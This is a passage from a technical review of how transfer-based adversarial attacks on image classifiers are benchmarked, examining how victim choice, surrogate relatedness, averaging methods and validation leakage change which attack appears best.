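An attack may succeed often on a victim related to the surrogate only because that victim is easy to fool from any surrogate. Naseer and colleagues' results can be used to check this. The table shows how often each victim gave the attacker's chosen label, averaged over ten labels, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Surrogate | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50-2 |
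|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | surrogate | 45.77% | 27.18% | 32.63% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.90% | surrogate | 57.11% | 56.80% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.15% | 81.64% | 80.56% | 78.25% |

Taken alone, the bottom row suggests that family makes no difference. A ResNet-50 surrogate does about as well on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 as on the two other ResNets. But the top row shows that ResNet-152 is a harder victim than DenseNet-121 when the surrogate is VGG-19. A simple way to allow for this is to compare the gap between the same two victims under two surrogates:

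$$(80.56 - 81.64) - (27.18 - 45.77) \approx 17.5$$

By this calculation, being related to ResNet-50 adds about 17.5 percentage points to the success rate against ResNet-152 and about 10 to the rate against WideResNet-50-2. Both figures are rough. Success from ResNet-50 is high enough that this alone may have shrunk the differences between victims. On the other hand, DenseNet also has skip connections, so it may be a partial relative of ResNet-50, which would make the estimates too low. A table with only one surrogate can't show how much of a victim's score is due to the relationship.

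Relatedness also varies within a family. Naseer and colleagues found that perturbations from ResNet-152 worked better on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 is the weaker network. Success fell as the difference in size between surrogate and victim grew, whichever was larger.

#### Training recipe

Naseer and colleagues also tried their attack on ResNet-50 victims trained in different ways. The surrogate was always an ordinary ResNet-50, so it had the same architecture as the victims.

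| Training of the ResNet-50 victim | Victim gives the chosen label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and versions with altered styles | 87.40% |
| AugMix (random mixtures of image alterations) | 73.09% |
| Only versions with altered styles | 30.17% |
| Adversarial training with a pixel limit of 0.5/255 | 4.63% |
| Adversarial training with a pixel limit of 1/255 | 0.56% |

The range is larger than any difference between architectures in the preceding table. The same attack from the same surrogate succeeds on VGG-19 78.15% of the time, so by this measure an ordinary ResNet-50 is closer to a VGG than to a ResNet-50 trained only on restyled pictures. Such training makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape, which would plausibly give it different weaknesses. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because adversarial training makes a network resist attacks from any surrogate,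 not just ordinary ones.

Training also affects how a model behaves as a surrogate, as with ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, which Li and colleagues compared. An evaluator who sorts models by architecture would put all three in one family and might include only one.

A shared training goal can also relate models with different architectures, as with the robust surrogates and victims in the work of Djilani and colleagues. Wang and colleagues therefore treat robust models as a family in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. A robust Swin and a robust ConvNeXt would count as related because of their training, even though their architectures are unrelated.

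#### Training data and distillation

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) suggests that attack success depends little on whether the surrogate and victim learned from the same images, as they usually do in these experiments. Its attack combines several checkpoints saved during one surrogate's training. The paper reports an average success rate of 98.4% with a surrogate trained on only 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attack also remained effective when surrogate and victim had no training images in common. But CIFAR-10 is an easy setting for attackers, and a rate so close to 100% could hide any effect of the data. The same test on ImageNet would be more informative.

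The surrogate's labels may not have to match the victim's either. Naseer and colleagues' generator worked with a surrogate that had learned image features without labels, and it outperformed earlier generators that relied on an ordinary classifier.

Distillation is a less obvious link between models. It trains a student model partly on a teacher model's outputs, so the student may acquire some of the teacher's weaknesses along with its skill. In Maho and colleagues' study, a distilled version of PiT was one of the rare models whose examples transferred well to every victim, and a distilled ResNetV2 was the best surrogate in one of the two cases they illustrate. These results are suggestive, but the study didn't compare otherwise identical models with and without distillation. Such a comparison would be useful because a transformer with a convolutional teacher may be partly related to convolutional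 surrogates, which readers couldn't tell from its name.

### High rates within families on medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that vision transformers are especially closely related to one another. The study ran seven attacks on four convolutional networks and three transformers, using chest X-rays and pictures of tissue, skin and eyes. Success rates were 91.1% to 93.4% between different transformers and 72% to 82.4% between different convolutional networks. The study concludes that an attacker with access to one transformer can reliably fool others.

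The experiment can't show how much belonging to the same family raises success, because it includes no transfers between convolutional networks and transformers. A more basic problem with the success rates is that the models used ImageNet weights without further training on the medical pictures, so they could not have learned the medical labels. Curl and colleagues count as a success every picture that the victim mislabels after the attack. Random guessing would already be wrong about 89% of the time on the tissue pictures, which have nine classes, 86% on the skin pictures and 80% on the eye pictures.

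Much of the reported success is therefore probably ordinary error, and the other results fit this explanation. Averaged over all the models, the success rates of the six attacks that use one surrogate range only from 80.5% to 81.4%. Inception-v3 mislabels between 81.2% and 82.4% of the pictures whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Raising the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 32/255 increases transfer among the convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Curl and colleagues interpret this result as evidence that success and perturbation size are largely independent, but a high error rate before the attack would produce the same pattern. The perturbations do have some effect, since convolutional networks mislabel 93% to 94% of the examples computed on the networks themselves.

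The seventh attack, which combines the gradients of all the surrogates in a family, has a transfer rate of 92.3%. The description implies that "all" includes the victim. If so, the attacker had direct access to the victim's gradients, which a transfer attack isn't supposed to use.

### When the attacker knows the family

Testing on related victims can be justified, because real attackers don't pick surrogates at random. They may know which architecture a product uses, or guess it because a few public models are so popular, and then choose the closest model they have. For such an attacker, success within the same architecture family is the relevant figure, and an average over unrelated models would make the victim look safer than it is.

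Maho and colleagues show that an attacker can also discover a suitable surrogate. Their method first sends the victim 200 ordinary photographs and compares its labels with those of each candidate surrogate. It then checks how easily each candidate's adversarial example fools the attacker's other models, which takes no further queries. With input diversity, the two steps together raise the score from −0.16 for a random surrogate to 0.40. The second step alone reaches 0.38, so an attacker can get nearly all of the gain without querying the victim while choosing. These figures exclude surrogates with the victim's architecture, which would probably score higher still.

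Knowing the victim's family also matters less when several surrogates are used. With input diversity, three random surrogates score 0.43, slightly more than a single carefully chosen one. The three that the selection method ranks highest score 0.64, so choosing still helps. Against one small transformer, three chosen surrogates score 0.56, while 20 random ones score 0.47.

Results on related victims are legitimate if the paper labels them as such and states what it assumes the attacker knows. *TransferBench* does this by making the homogeneous case a separate scenario. An average over the customary panel hides the distinction by combining five related victims and one unrelated victim into a single figure, which readers are likely to take as success on unknown models.

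Even for an attacker who knows the family, the panel is a poor test. Knowing that a product uses a ResNet-50 doesn't reveal how its makers trained it, and in Naseer and colleagues' experiment a change in training alone lowered success from 87.40% to 0.56%. A fair test of this attacker would use victims with the same architecture but different training. The customary panel has only two victims with Inception-v3's architecture, and both come from the same defence.

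## Can a different panel, or a different way of averaging, change which attack wins?

For many pairs of attacks, a different panel or a different way of averaging over the same panel can change which attack wins. Many attacks in the published benchmarks lead only on some kinds of victim, and authors usually decide how much weight each kind gets when they choose the models to test, without discussing it.

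### Two winners from one set of results

DeCoWA and L2T, two of the strongest attacks in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, show how the winner can change. DeCoWA warps images elastically, while L2T learns at each step which combination of image transformations to apply. Both attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Victim | DeCoWA | L2T | L2T's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.7% | 95.1% | −3.6 |
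| MobileNet-v2 | 97.7% | 94.2% | −3.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 94.2% | 90.7% | −3.5 |
| *Mean of the three convolutional networks* | 96.9% | 93.3% | −3.5 |
| ViT | 59.8% | 63.2% | +3.4 |
| PiT | 63.9% | 80.6% | +16.7 |
| Visformer | 82.6% | 88.0% | +5.4 |
| Swin | 75.6% | 86.4% | +10.8 |
| *Mean of the four transformer-type models* | 70.5% | 79.6% | +9.1 |

DeCoWA wins on every convolutional network and L2T on every transformer-type model. If the convolutional networks carry a share *w* of the total weight, DeCoWA has the higher average when

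$$3.53\,w > 9.08\,(1-w), \qquad \text{that is, when}\quad w > \frac{9.08}{3.53+9.08} \approx 0.72$$

A panel of three convolutional networks and one average transformer gives the convolutional networks 75% of the weight, so DeCoWA beats L2T by 90.3% to 89.9%. Adding a second average transformer lowers the convolutional networks' share to 60%, and L2T wins by 87.8% to 86.3%.

Adding one transformer can make the panel more varied, but the choice of transformer can decide which attack wins. DeCoWA stays ahead if the fourth victim is ViT or Visformer, L2T wins by 1.5 points if it is PiT, and the two attacks are practically level if it is Swin.

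The same reasoning works for any pair of attacks. If the first attack leads by *a* points on one kind of victim and the second leads by *b* points on the rest, the first wins when that kind of victim has more than *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the total weight. So an attack with a large lead on a few victims can win overall despite losing on most of the panel.

Wang and colleagues' table of attacks that transform the input has 19 entries. DeCoWA ranks second on the convolutional networks and sixth on the transformer-type models, while L2T ranks fourth on the former and second on the latter. OPS beats both of them on every victim, so it comes first on either panel. Without OPS, DeCoWA would win on the convolutional networks and L2T on the transformer-type models.

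### Reversals between kinds of victim

Yu and colleagues list four cases in which the order of two attacks reverses. In three, the reversal comes from changing the victims. The fourth compares transfer from ResNet-50 to transformers with transfer from one transformer to another, so the change of surrogate could also explain the reversal.

The next table averages their results for six attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) calculates the gradient as if some non-linear layers were linear. The interaction-reduced attack penalises interactions between different parts of the perturbation.

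| Attack | 3 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 4 spiking networks | 3 dynamic networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 34.0% | 3.4% | 45.4% | 8.4% |
| Translation-invariant | 28.8% | 4.6% | 48.1% | 26.0% |
| Momentum | 52.2% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 20.1% |
| Interaction-reduced | 59.3% | 9.9% | 60.2% | 16.5% |
| LinBP | 80.0% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 23.3% |
| Skip gradient | 70.8% | 16.3% | 68.7% | 23.6% |

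LinBP beats the skip-gradient attack by about nine points on the convolutional networks but loses to it on all seven transformers. The interaction-reduced attack beats the momentum attack on convolutional networks and transformers but loses to it on spiking and dynamic networks.

The translation-invariant attack changes rank the most of the nine attacks that Yu and colleagues ran with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It has the lowest average success rate on the convolutional networks and the highest on the dynamic ones. Its success on the dynamic networks comes partly from the setting they chose for those networks, which is the hardest for most attacks but not for this one. So a victim's settings can change the ranking, as can the choice of victims.

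The reversal between LinBP and the skip-gradient attack also appears in Wang and colleagues' results. LinBP leads by 72.1% to 64.9% on the three convolutional networks and trails by 30.7% to 33.9% on the transformer-type models, although it does better on Visformer. The published averages over all thirteen models are almost identical, at 46.6% for LinBP and 46.5% for the skip-gradient attack. The two studies used different images, numbers of steps and victims, so the reversal is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment.

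The same problem arises in other parts of machine learning. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed that the choice of benchmark tasks alone can significantly alter the relative performance of algorithms. They argue that this can bias the direction of research, because a benchmark implies a judgement about what matters. Similarly, researchers who tested attacks on a panel of convolutional networks would have an incentive to develop attacks like LinBP, even if they had no particular interest in convolutional victims.

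### TA-Bench

Li and colleagues built TA-Bench, a benchmark with more than 30 attacks, partly because earlier papers had tested too few kinds of model. It uses ten ImageNet models:

- five convolutional networks: ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B
- four transformers: ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B
- Mixer-B, which processes patches without either convolution or attention.

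Each of the ten models is the surrogate in turn, with the other nine as victims. The main experiments use 5,000 images, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps of 1/255. The results below are the victims' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

#### Two trained generators

For attacks that train a generator, Li and colleagues used a ResNet-152 surrogate and tested on all ten models. Which of two such attacks, BIA or CDA, does better depends on the choice of victims.

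| Victims | Accuracy after BIA | Accuracy after CDA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 | 26.3% | 41.3% |
| The other seven models | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| All ten models | 68.2% | 70.0% |

BIA leads CDA by an average of 15 points on the three older convolutional networks. It trails by an average of 4 points on the other seven victims, though it still wins on two of them, EfficientNetV2-M and Mixer-B. BIA therefore has the higher average over all ten, but it would lose if the three older networks carried less than about 21% of the weight. Counting wins would give a tie, because each attack wins on five victims.

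Dividing victims into convolutional networks and transformers is not enough, as ConvNeXt-B shows. It is convolutional, but CDA reduces its accuracy to 72.0% and BIA only to 87.1%, a larger gap in CDA's favour than on any of the four transformers. Adding ConvNeXt-B as another convolutional victim would have moved the result towards CDA.

#### Retrained surrogates

In the next table, four methods retrain a ResNet-50 surrogate before attacking it, and the baseline runs the same attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate. MoreBayesian fine-tunes the surrogate and then attacks many slightly different versions of it. The "basic" column uses I-FGSM. The other two columns use a stronger procedure that adds noise to the image, resizes and shifts it, drops parts of the perturbation at random and uses a form of momentum.

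| Surrogate | Nine ordinary victims, basic | Nine ordinary victims, stronger | Three robust victims, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% | 94.17% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% | 93.25% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% | 92.97% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% | 88.32% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% | 86.37% |

With the stronger procedure, MoreBayesian wins clearly on ordinary victims, where RFA and DRA do worse than an unmodified surrogate. On the robust victims, RFA and DRA rank first and second. Li and colleagues attribute RFA's success there to the adversarial training that its surrogate shares with the victims. A paper could present RFA as either the best or the second worst of the five methods by choosing between these two sets of victims.

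The winners also differ between the first two columns, which have the same victims. The stronger optimisation procedure improves MoreBayesian by 36 points and RFA by less than five, and makes DRA slightly worse. Using the same panel is therefore not enough for a fair comparison if the attacks use different optimisation procedures.

The same thing happened to NAA, which attacks the neurons that contribute most to the correct label. Built on I-FGSM, it was the best of the attacks that change the gradient calculation, averaging 72.65% over all surrogates and victims, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM alone. Built on the stronger procedure, it averaged 42.60%, no better than the 42.42% of that procedure alone. Li and colleagues also tested variance tuning, the interaction-reduced attack and TAIG, which all average gradients over several altered copies of the image. Simple baselines that used the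 same alterations and the same number of gradient calculations outperformed all three. Much of the published advantage of these methods may therefore come from averaging gradients.

#### Averages over surrogates

Most papers average over victims for one surrogate. TA-Bench also reports the mean of these averages across all surrogates, and the results for the best and worst surrogates. These figures are useful because a ranking can also depend on the surrogate. When both attacks are built on I-FGSM, FIA, which disturbs important features in a middle layer, is stronger than NAA from ResNet-50 (68.48% compared with 70.34%) and from VGG-19. NAA is stronger from each of the other eight surrogates, and its overall average is better by more than seven points.

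An attacker who knows which surrogate works best can choose it, so the best result is the relevant one for them. The worst result shows how badly an uninformed choice could turn out. But some attacks run on only a few architectures, so their worst result covers fewer surrogates. In TA-Bench, the attack that skips gradients through attention has the best worst-surrogate result, 31.50%, compared with 58.62% for the stronger procedure alone. The second figure comes from Inception-v3, on which the attention method can't run. On the four transformers that both can use, the stronger procedure's worst result is 45.24%, which cuts the attention method's advantage from about 27 points to about 14.

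A similar problem affects comparisons between surrogates, because TA-Bench excludes each surrogate from its own victim panel. With the skip-gradient attack, average accuracy falls to 31.97% across ResNet-50's nine victims and to 28.80% across ViT-B's nine. But ResNet-50 is tested on ViT-B, its hardest victim, while ViT-B is tested on ResNet-50. On the eight victims they share, the averages are 29.93% and 28.65%, so about three-fifths of ViT-B's lead came from the difference in victims. On VGG-19 and Inception-v3 alone, ResNet-50 is the far stronger surrogate, with an average of 5.3% compared with 32.4% for ViT-B.

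### Different averages over the same victims

An evaluator can also change which attack wins without replacing any victims, for example by including the surrogate in the average. Wang and colleagues do this, and it accounts for about a quarter of L2T's two-point lead over DeCoWA in their published averages, because L2T fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, 99.5% of the time and DeCoWA fools it 92.6% of the time.

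For another pair in the same benchmark, the order depends on whether the average includes ResNet-50. IAA, which smooths the ResNet's activation functions, has a published average of 48.1%, and MTA, which trains its own surrogate, has 47.0%. ResNet-50 is IAA's surrogate but an ordinary victim for MTA, so the two averages do not measure the same thing. Without the ResNet-50 column, MTA leads by 45.2% to 43.7%.

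#### Three protocols

Yu and colleagues proposed three protocols in place of an average over convolutional networks, each using all 18 of their models:

1. Protocol 1 averages the outputs of the 18 models and records how often the adversarial examples fool this combined classifier.
2. Protocol 2 counts how many of the 18 models each example fools and reports the average number.
3. Protocol 3 counts an example as a success only if it fools all 18.

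The table compares LinBP and the skip-gradient attack under these protocols and several other summaries, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate for both. The first five rows use the published success rates on the other 17 models.

| Summary | LinBP | Skip gradient | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 42.4% | 39.5% | LinBP |
| Number of victims on which it leads | 9 | 8 | LinBP |
| Median victim | 23.3% | 30.3% | Skip gradient |
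| Geometric mean | 26.8% | 29.5% | Skip gradient |
| Hardest victim | 2.7% | 4.8% | Skip gradient |
| Protocol 1: combined classifier | 13.44% | 21.62% | Skip gradient |
| Protocol 2: average number fooled | 8.29 | 7.74 | LinBP |
| Protocol 3: all 18 fooled | 0.52% | 1.22% | Skip gradient |

The ordinary mean compares attacks by percentage points, so LinBP's leads of up to 20 points on spiking networks outweigh its deficits of two to seven points on transformers. The geometric mean compares them by ratios. On the largest ViT, the skip-gradient attack succeeds 1.7 times as often as LinBP, which affects the geometric mean more than the difference between 91.5% and 85.4% on VGG-16. Someone estimating the number of successful attacks needs the ordinary mean, while someone who cares about progress on hard victims may prefer the geometric one.

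Protocol 2 gives almost no information beyond the ordinary mean, because the average number of models fooled is roughly the sum of the 18 success rates. For LinBP that sum is 8.21, close to the published 8.29. The total also includes the surrogate, which adds about one success per image even if the attack transfers to no other model.

Protocol 1 gives more influence to victims that resist the attack. If the seven transformers each still give the correct label a probability of 90%, and the other 11 models give it none, its average probability is 35%. To beat it, a wrong label needs an average probability of more than 57% across those 11 models. Fooling 11 of 18 models is not enough if they choose different wrong labels, which probably explains why protocol 1 favours the skip-gradient attack. Yu and colleagues describe the combination in one place as an average of probabilities and in another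 as an average of logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. With logits, a model whose scores are unusually large could dominate the result.

Protocol 3 is the strictest, and even the best attack succeeds on only 5.56% of images under it. If the skip-gradient attack's successes on the 17 victims were independent, only about one image in a billion would fool them all, but 1.22% did (61 of 5,000). Different models therefore tend to fail on the same pictures, and some pictures are evidently much easier to attack than others, whichever model is the victim. Under protocol 3, adding a victim can lower the result but never raise it, so results from panels of different sizes are not comparable.

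An attack can rank first on one protocol and near the bottom on another. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ILA, which increases the perturbation's effect on a middle layer, fools an average of 5.52 models, the most of the eight attacks. It ranks sixth on protocol 1 and ties for last on protocol 3, where two of its 5,000 images fool every model. The sixth place may be wrong because of a misprint in the variance tuning results. The table gives that attack an average of 0.06 models fooled but also reports that 1.40% of its images fool all 18, which is impossible because those images alone would bring the average to 0.25. If the 1.40% belongs to protocol 1, ILA ranks fifth there.

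#### The spread between victims

Liu and colleagues report the standard deviation over victims as well as the mean, and treat a lower standard deviation as better. The spread is worth reporting, but a low value is not necessarily good, since an attack that failed on every victim would have a standard deviation of zero. The standard deviation also depends on which models are included. In their results, the US-MM attack has a mean of 65.0% and a standard deviation of 24.2 points over eight models, including the surrogate. Without the surrogate, the mean is 60.0% and the standard deviation is 21.1 points.

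The choice of victims probably deserves more attention than the way their results are averaged. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) examines benchmarks that compare statistical methods on real data sets, which play the role that victims play in transfer studies. It reports that a suitable combination of options could make almost every method look best or worst. The choice of data sets and of performance measure had a large effect on the rankings, while the way of combining results had a smaller but still noticeable one. The way of averaging can still decide which attack wins when the results on different victims conflict, as the comparison of LinBP with the skip-gradient attack shows.

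### Why a thousand images do not make up for six victims

The same study found that rankings become more variable as the number of data sets falls. To see why this also applies to victims, consider the difference between two attacks, averaged over *m* victims and *n* images. If the victims were independent random draws from the population of classifiers, and the images from the population of pictures, the variance of that average would be about

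$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{VI}^2}{mn}$$

The first term comes from victims that favour one attack or the other, the second from images that do so, and the third from particular combinations of victim and image. More images shrink the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. With six victims, the variance is therefore at least σ²ᵥ/6, however many images are used.

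Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, prove a similar result for rankings of AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software through which the model uses tools. Some models work better with one scaffold than another, just as some attacks work better on one kind of victim. If attacks replace models, victims replace scaffolds and images replace tasks, their formula gives the highest reliability that unlimited images could achieve:

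$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_{AV}^2/m}$$

Here σ²_A is the variance between the attacks' true averages, and σ²_AV is the variance from attacks doing better on some victims than on others. A reliability of 1 means the panel's scores reflect only the true averages. If the two variances are equal, six independent victims limit the reliability to 0.86 and two limit it to 0.67. In the agent benchmarks Hardy and colleagues examined where the small number of scaffolds was the main source of uncertainty, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Nobody appears to have estimated the corresponding figure for transfer attacks.

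#### Related victims count for less

Six related victims contain less information than six unrelated ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains the standard correction for a similar problem, in which many test prompts come from the same few templates. If *m* observations all have a correlation ρ with one another, they are worth only

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

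independent ones. Six victims with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.7 unrelated victims. However many more relatives an author adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is two in this case. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and it refers to how the difference between two attacks varies across victims. A panel dominated by Inception networks may have a higher or lower one.

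#### Resampling the panel

To estimate this uncertainty, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the differences between two systems on the same test items, rather than comparing two separate averages. With victims as the test items, taking the difference on each one removes the difficulty it presents to both attacks. Over the seven undefended victims, L2T's success rate averages 3.7 points higher than DeCoWA's. The standard error of that lead is 7.3 points if the two sets of success rates are treated as unrelated, and 3.0 points if it is calculated from the seven differences.

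The uncertainty from having only 1,000 images is smaller. Even if chance variation in the images affected all seven victims in the same direction, it would add a standard error of only about 1.5 points, provided that images easy for one attack also tend to be easy for the other. If the seven victims are treated as independent, the usual 95% interval for L2T's average lead runs from −3.7 to +11.0 points, so the results on these victims can't establish which attack would do better on other models.

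An evaluator can also resample the panel by drawing seven victims at random from the seven, allowing repeats, and calculating the average difference. Repeating the draw many times shows how often the winner changes. Drawing whole families instead of individual victims allows for the relatedness of victims in the same family. The table gives the results when every family counts equally.

| Units drawn | Number of units | L2T's average lead | Share of draws in which L2T leads |
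|---|---|---|---|
| Individual victims | 7 | 3.7 points | about 90% |
| Convolutional networks; ViT; PiT and Visformer; Swin | 4 | 5.4 points | 96% |
| Convolutional networks; transformer-type models | 2 | 2.8 points | 75% |

In the last row, a quarter of the draws contain the convolutional family twice, and DeCoWA wins those. Half contain one of each family and a quarter contain the transformers twice, and L2T wins all of these, which gives the 75%. Because only three different averages are possible, that figure is very weak evidence about unseen models.

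The row with four families, which follows the groups that Hwang and colleagues found, looks more favourable to L2T for a different reason. It splits the transformers into three families but keeps the convolutional networks in one, so the transformers get three-quarters of the weight. The higher percentage comes from this weighting and is not evidence that L2T's lead is more certain. An evaluator who resamples families should therefore define them before seeing the results and report the weights with the percentage.

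Miller also gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. If the members of a group always give the same result, the formula treats the group as a single observation. The formula raises the standard error of L2T's lead from 3.0 to 4.5 points when the seven victims are divided into convolutional networks and transformer-type models.

Even this larger figure is too optimistic, because two groups are far too few to estimate it well. A common remedy is to widen the interval more when there are fewer groups, and *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) includes this among the tests it compares. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate when there are many groups, but 12.7 when there are only two. In this example, that is 57 points on either side, which is too wide to be useful for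 comparing attacks.

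## When is a victim model truly held out?

A victim model is truly held out if nothing about it influenced the attack before the final test. Even if the model was not a surrogate, researchers may have chosen the attack's settings by looking at results on it. Where published results allow a comparison, attacks usually gain less on held-out victims than on models that influenced their design, although most rankings stay the same. Even a held-out victim has usually been trained on the same images as the surrogate, which gives the attack an advantage that a real attacker may not have.

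### Three roles for a model

A model can play one of three roles in a transfer experiment. A surrogate supplies the gradients from which the attacker computes the perturbation. A validation victim supplies only results, which the attacker uses to choose settings such as the number of steps. The attacker learns nothing from a held-out victim until the attack is final. These roles correspond to training, validation and test data in ordinary machine learning, but they apply to models, so testing a validation victim on new images does not make it held out.

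Authors can easily turn a reported victim into a validation victim when they choose how many steps to run an attack. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on unseen models, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet for longer than the usual 40 steps. The success rate of one attack, which combines momentum with input diversity, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. But another attack did best against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 after about ten steps, even though its loss on the surrogates kept rising. An attacker therefore can't tell from the surrogates when to stop, and an author who finds the best stopping point on the reported victims uses information that a transfer attacker lacks.

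*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) reports that the momentum attack transfers best at an intermediate step. To compare attacks fairly, it chooses the step for each image by leave-one-out validation, using results on the other images. Each image is held out when its own step is chosen, but the victim model isn't, because those results come from the victim under test.

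A rough calculation shows how large the resulting bias can be. Suppose an author tries ten settings that work equally well on classifiers in general, but whose success on any one victim varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. On six independent victims, the setting that looks best will appear better than it is by about

$$1.54 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points},$$

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. More images would not remove this bias, but reporting the chosen setting on six new victims would.

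### When the surrogates come from the panel

The effect is much larger when an attack's surrogates are also in the panel. The momentum attack that won the 2017 competition used all seven networks of the usual panel as surrogates, so none of them is a held-out victim for that entry. The fourth-placed attack, a trained generator, used five of the seven.

An experiment by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, described in the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues, shows how such an overlap affects the results. Berdibekov, whose defence came fourth, kept Inception-v4 out of all his surrogate ensembles. One ensemble had seven undefended networks, and another had five undefended and four defended ones. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each network mislabelled, with a perturbation limit of 16.

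| Network | Seven undefended surrogates | Five undefended and four defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 trained on its own examples | 41.3% | 100% (surrogate) |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 38.1% | 99.4% (surrogate) |
| IncRes-v2ens | 23.8% | 95.0% (surrogate) |
| Inception-v4 | 80.6% | 62.5% |

The average success rate over the four networks rises from 46% to 89%, but success on the only network that was never a surrogate falls by 18 points. Berdibekov probably used only 160 images, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/160, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. The defended surrogates may still have helped against other defended victims, but the experiment can't show this because every defended network he tested was in the second ensemble.

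Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, reported results for his surrogates and held-out victims separately. His untargeted attack computed gradients on seven networks, using random distortions of the image. He tested it on 18,000 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 labels correctly, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Network | Role | Defended? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | surrogate | no | 96.7% |
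| ResNet-50 | surrogate | no | 92.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | surrogate | no | 92.3% |
| Inception-v4 | held out | no | 91.7% |
| IncRes-v2ens | surrogate | yes | 87.4% |
| Inception-v3 trained on its own examples | surrogate | yes | 83.7% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | held out | yes | 62.8% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | held out | yes | 58.1% |

The 87.4% success rate of Huang's attack on IncRes-v2ens is not a transfer result, because the attack used that network's gradients. The attack fooled the held-out undefended network almost as often as the undefended surrogates. Among defended networks, however, its success rate was about 25 points lower on those held out, so 87.4% is far too high an estimate for unseen defended models.

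Even the two lower figures may be too high for unrelated defended models. Both held-out networks have the same architecture as two of the surrogates and the same type of defence as IncRes-v2ens. Huang also chose the step sizes, and the surrogates for each step, by trial and error on the competition's development images. He doesn't report which models he used for this, so he could have used the networks he calls held out as validation victims.

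### Defences that the attackers had not seen

The competition had a stronger safeguard. The organisers themselves ran each attack program in an isolated container and tried its output on every rival defence, so no team could adjust its attack after seeing the final results.

Teams could test their entries on the public images in three optional development rounds in August and September 2017. They could therefore use the defences in those rounds as validation victims, and some of those defences probably changed little before the final. But the final used secret images, and teams could revise their defences until the deadline.

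Averaged over perturbation limits from 4 to 16, Huang's attack fooled the final defences 77.7% of the time and the winning attack 78.2%. Against the defence that resisted each attack best, Huang's succeeded 34.1% of the time and the winner's 13.6%. These results test transfer much better than either team's results on its own surrogates. But the defences that came second and fourth both used IncRes-v2ens, which was a surrogate for both attacks, so the attackers had part of each defence even though they had not seen the whole.

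### BETAK's pseudo-victims

An attack can also use extra models openly and mark them in its results. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization and Dynamic Sequence Truncation*, do this for their attack BETAK. Its surrogate is a ResNet-50, and it uses Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as "pseudo-victims", models that stand in for the unknown victims while the attack is running. It works as follows:

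1. From a starting perturbation, the attacker runs up to ten steps of an ordinary attack on the surrogate.
2. The attacker measures how well the result fools the pseudo-victims.
3. The attacker traces the gradient of this measurement back through the surrogate's steps and adjusts the starting perturbation to make the next result transfer better.
4. The process repeats, ten times in the untargeted tests.

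The attacker computes gradients on the pseudo-victims, so they are closer to surrogates than to validation victims. Liu and colleagues mark them with an asterisk so readers can separate them from the other seven victims. The table compares BETAK with BPA, the best earlier method in the same test, at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Victim | BPA | BETAK | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (pseudo-victim) | 35.4% | 53.3% | 18.0 |
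| Inception-ResNet-v2 (pseudo-victim) | 30.1% | 45.1% | 15.0 |
| DenseNet | 70.7% | 74.7% | 4.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 68.9% | 74.5% | 5.6 |
| PNASNet | 32.5% | 42.5% | 10.0 |
| SENet | 42.0% | 49.9% | 7.9 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 22.7% | 30.8% | 8.1 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 19.3% | 24.9% | 5.6 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 12.4% | 17.6% | 5.2 |

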